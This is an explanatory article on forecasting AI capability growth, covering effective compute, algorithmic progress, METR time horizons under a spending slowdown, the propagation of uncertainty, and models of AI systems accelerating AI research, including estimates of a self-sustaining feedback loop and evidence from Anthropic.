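At 3-fold, a thousandfold gain in effective compute takes 2.5 years before the slowdown. After the slowdown, it takes 3.6 years if algorithms are independent and 5.2 years if they are not.

An algorithmic rate of 3-fold that continues through the slowdown gives almost the same forecast as a rate of 10-fold that does not. A forecaster therefore needs to know both the past rate and how much of it depends on growing compute.

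### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues worked out the proportional case for METR's time horizon. Their model has two parts. The horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. Finding improvements may get harder as efficiency rises, so efficiency settles into growing at a fixed multiple of the growth in experimental compute:

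growth of efficiency = (λ / β) × growth of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the horizon follows:

growth of horizon = ε × (1 + λ / β) × growth of compute

The factor ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises 1% and methods stay fixed. It is estimated at 0.45, and λ/β at OpenAI is estimated at 0.95. Together these estimates imply that 1% more compute eventually lengthens the horizon by about 0.9%, roughly half directly and half through better methods.

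For future compute, the forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumes steady growth after that. Compute stays near its past trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows. Models reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 under the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown begins.

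The result changes little if human researchers also contribute to algorithms: halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The result depends much more on whether returns to compute diminish. Within the Llama and Qwen model families, the horizon rose slightly less steeply with compute at the top of the range. When Whitfill and colleagues included this flattening in the forecast, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

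The starting trend matters just as much. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, gives a simple extrapolation from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a working month takes about eight more doublings. At 218 days per doubling, that would take 4.8 years from o1's release, which gives 2029. At the four-month doubling time that METR measured for 2024 and 2025, it would take less than three years, which gives 2027. In that case, the slowdown in OpenAI's projections would begin too late to delay the milestone. If the estimate of o1's horizon were off by a factor of two, either date would move by one doubling, which is only four to seven months.

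The delays are best read as an estimate of how a slowdown could affect milestones that come after it. They also leave out any research that speeds itself up without more compute.

### Extrapolating capability or its inputs

Direct extrapolation needs only a capability measure and a slope. The ECI frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024 (Epoch AI), so a forecaster starting from the November 2026 record of 174 would expect about 188 a year later. This method includes the effects of post-training, inference and anything else that has been raising scores, even if nobody can measure them. It fails when the slope changes, as happened when reasoning models arrived, and it cannot predict the effect of a fall in investment.

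A driver-based forecast can represent such a fall, but it needs a growth rate for every driver and a rule for converting effective compute into capability. The conversion is a serious weakness. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a regression across models in which ECI rises about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of *e* (2.72), or 15 points for each tenfold increase. With the totals in the table of drivers, this predicts that ECI will rise 18 points a year if algorithms improve 3-fold a year and 26 if they improve 10-fold, but the measured rate is 14. One likely reason for the gap is that the regression's estimate of the effect of compute includes some of the effect of better methods.

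A forecaster can avoid this conversion by scaling the observed trend, assuming that ECI keeps its past relationship with the logarithm of effective compute. With algorithmic progress at 3-fold, the spending slowdown would then reduce ECI growth from 14 points a year to about 9.7 if algorithmic progress is independent of compute, or 6.8 if it slows with compute. Whitfill and colleagues apply the same method to time horizons. The method uses the drivers only to estimate how the future will differ from the past, which is much less demanding than using them to predict capability from scratch.

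For forecasts of up to about a year, the direct trend works better, because most of the relevant models are already in development and a change in spending has little time to take effect. For two or three years ahead, the trend is still a good starting point, but forecasters can use data centre construction and financing to judge whether compute will keep growing. Beyond that, forecasting without the drivers means assuming that spending will keep multiplying indefinitely.

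Direct measures can also help check longer forecasts. In simulations with artificial data, Epoch AI's method for calculating capability scores reliably detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. Real releases are less regular, so confirming a change in the trend will usually take longer.

### Carrying uncertainty through

It is better to give each driver a probability distribution and combine the distributions than to multiply single best guesses, which hides most of the uncertainty. Epoch AI did this when it projected how many models would exceed various compute thresholds. Its 80% intervals reflect uncertainty about price-performance, the length of training runs and how developers divide compute between models.

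Simple cases need no simulation. If the drivers are independent and their uncertainty is roughly symmetrical in orders of magnitude, the combined half-width is:

total half-width = √(hardware² + spending² + algorithms²)

Ho's interval gives algorithms a half-width of 0.70 OOM a year around a centre of 1.00. Suppose that spending growth has an 80% interval of 2- to 6-fold, a half-width of 0.24. Epoch AI's interval for hardware, narrowed from 90% to 80%, gives 0.03. The square root of the sum of their squares gives a total half-width of 0.74, so effective compute grows by between 1.0 and 2.5 OOM a year. Adding the low ends together and the high ends together would give 0.7 to 2.7, which is too wide because the drivers are unlikely to all be at their low ends or all at their high ends at once.

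Algorithms account for 89% of the variance in this example, so more precise figures for chip prices would barely narrow the forecast. Over three years, the forecast interval runs from less than a thousandfold to more than 20 million-fold, though a forecaster who trusts the 3- to 6-fold range would get a much narrower interval.

The drivers are probably not independent, since spending also pays for experiments. A correlation of 0.5 between spending and algorithms would increase the half-width from 0.74 to 0.84.

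Distributions over growth rates also don't account for the possibility that the model itself is wrong. An older driver-based model from Epoch AI gave a high chance of transformative AI by 2050, but its developers warned that this was not their overall view. A forecaster can address doubts about a model's structure by running several models, such as one with a spending slowdown and one without, and giving each a probability.

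### When AI speeds up AI research

In all the calculations so far, algorithms improve at a given rate per year or in step with compute. This assumption stops being reasonable if AI systems do much of the research, because algorithmic efficiency and the systems' capability then depend on each other.

Thomas Kwa built a small model of this loop in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Kwa was partly reacting to that model's dependence on a single parameter, which describes whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially and can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model has two equations:

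growth rate of *S* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(−β)

*f* = σ(*v* × (ln(*C* × *S*) − ln *E*))

The terms have these meanings:

- *S* is algorithmic efficiency and *C* is compute, so *C* × *S* is effective compute.
- *L* is the number of human researchers and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do.
- α and ζ set how much research gains from more labour and more compute, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.
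- *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly automation spreads as effective compute grows.
- σ is the S-shaped curve that also appears in the ECI formula.

The feedback loop depends on *f*, the share of tasks that AI has taken over. As *f* rises, people concentrate on the remaining tasks, and the labour available for each rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − *f*). Kwa assumed that *f* was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, that efficiency was then growing 5-fold a year, and that compute would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. Sampling the parameters from distributions gave a median date of 2032 for AI able to do 99% of AI research and development.

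In Kwa's model, the date of 99% automation does not depend on runaway growth. With mid-range values, 99% automation raises the labour term 100-fold, but that term's exponent, α, is only about 0.21, so research output rises by a factor of 100^0.21, or 2.6. Most of the growth in output comes from more compute, and AI's help mainly offsets the rising difficulty of research. If efficiency kept growing 5-fold a year with no feedback, the same values would give 99% automation around the start of 2032.

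Kwa cautiously assumed that AI never automates every task, cannot make up for a bottleneck in one task by doing more of another, and never acquires superhuman judgement about which research to pursue. The forecast date is fairly stable. Setting β to 0.9, near the top of its range, gives 2034, and the date moves past 2036 only if research also proves very slow to automate.

That stability arises partly because the sampling varies the model's parameters but never its equations. Nobody can test the equations on older data, since AI did little AI research before 2025. Kwa put limited weight on the exact dates and said the main uncertainties were how to measure algorithmic progress and how much real work a given amount of effective compute can automate.

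### Whether the feedback sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose authors include Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, asks when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in researchers or compute. The condition is a product of three numbers:

*u* × *r* × *k* > 1

Suppose a model gains one ECI point. Research effort rises by a fraction *u*, which raises algorithmic efficiency by *r* × *u*, which raises ECI by another *r* × *u* × *k* points. If this second gain is more than one point, each round of improvement is larger than the last.

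The paper sets *k* to 6.5, the slope from the regression of ECI on compute, and *r* to 1, because efficiency and research effort have both grown about 3-fold a year. With these values, acceleration sustains itself if one ECI point makes research at least 1 / 6.5, or 15%, more productive. To roughly estimate the actual gain, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported a 4-fold boost from AI in 2026, which works out to about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16), below the 15% threshold.

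The comparison depends on how fast efficiency is growing, the same uncertain estimate that determines which driver is largest. If research effort still grows 3-fold a year but efficiency grows faster, *r* rises and the threshold falls.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | *r* | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6× a year | 1.6 | 9.4% |
| 10× a year | 2.1 | 7.3% |

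At Ho's 10-fold rate, the 9% estimate would exceed the threshold. Two other corrections would have the opposite effect. The 4-fold boost is self-reported and probably too high, and a 2-fold boost would give only 4% per point. Research effort may also be growing much faster than 3-fold, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. In a note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration very loose and describe it as a first draft (METR (2026)). They consider the effect of capability on research the most uncertain link, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

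Feedback could also produce a burst of progress that fades. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples. Results from the NanoGPT speedrun are consistent with this model. An agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agent's curve comes from a single run, so it shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

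A burst can also fade because AI improves only part of the process. If two steps of training each use half the compute and AI eliminates nearly all the compute needed for one of them, the total falls by only about half. Further gains must come from the other step. AI might also become excellent at research whose results a computer can check, such as speeding up code, while abilities that are harder to test improve slowly.

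### The evidence from Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, now all expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The most bullish of them had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

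Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That condition matters because a one-time doubling of speed would produce far less progress than repeated doublings. nostalgebraist argued that Anthropic's doubling is a delayed gain from reasoning training, in which case it would not repeat.

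In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the evidence moved him strongly towards expecting full automation of AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards. If METR is right to attribute a twofold speedup to extra AI labour, a shortage of compute does not yet prevent such gains, but it could still become the limit at a fourfold or tenfold speedup.

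In August 2025, the median expert in a METR pilot study gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Using the 3-fold figures in the table of drivers, that would be a rise from 1.2 to about 3.6 OOM a year. Both groups answered before the evidence from Anthropic, so a forecaster today should probably assign a higher chance.

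For dates after 2027, a forecaster should keep self-accelerating research as a separate scenario with its own probability instead of averaging it into the growth rate. A 20% chance of 3.6 OOM a year and an 80% chance of 1.2 average to 1.7, a rate expected in neither scenario.
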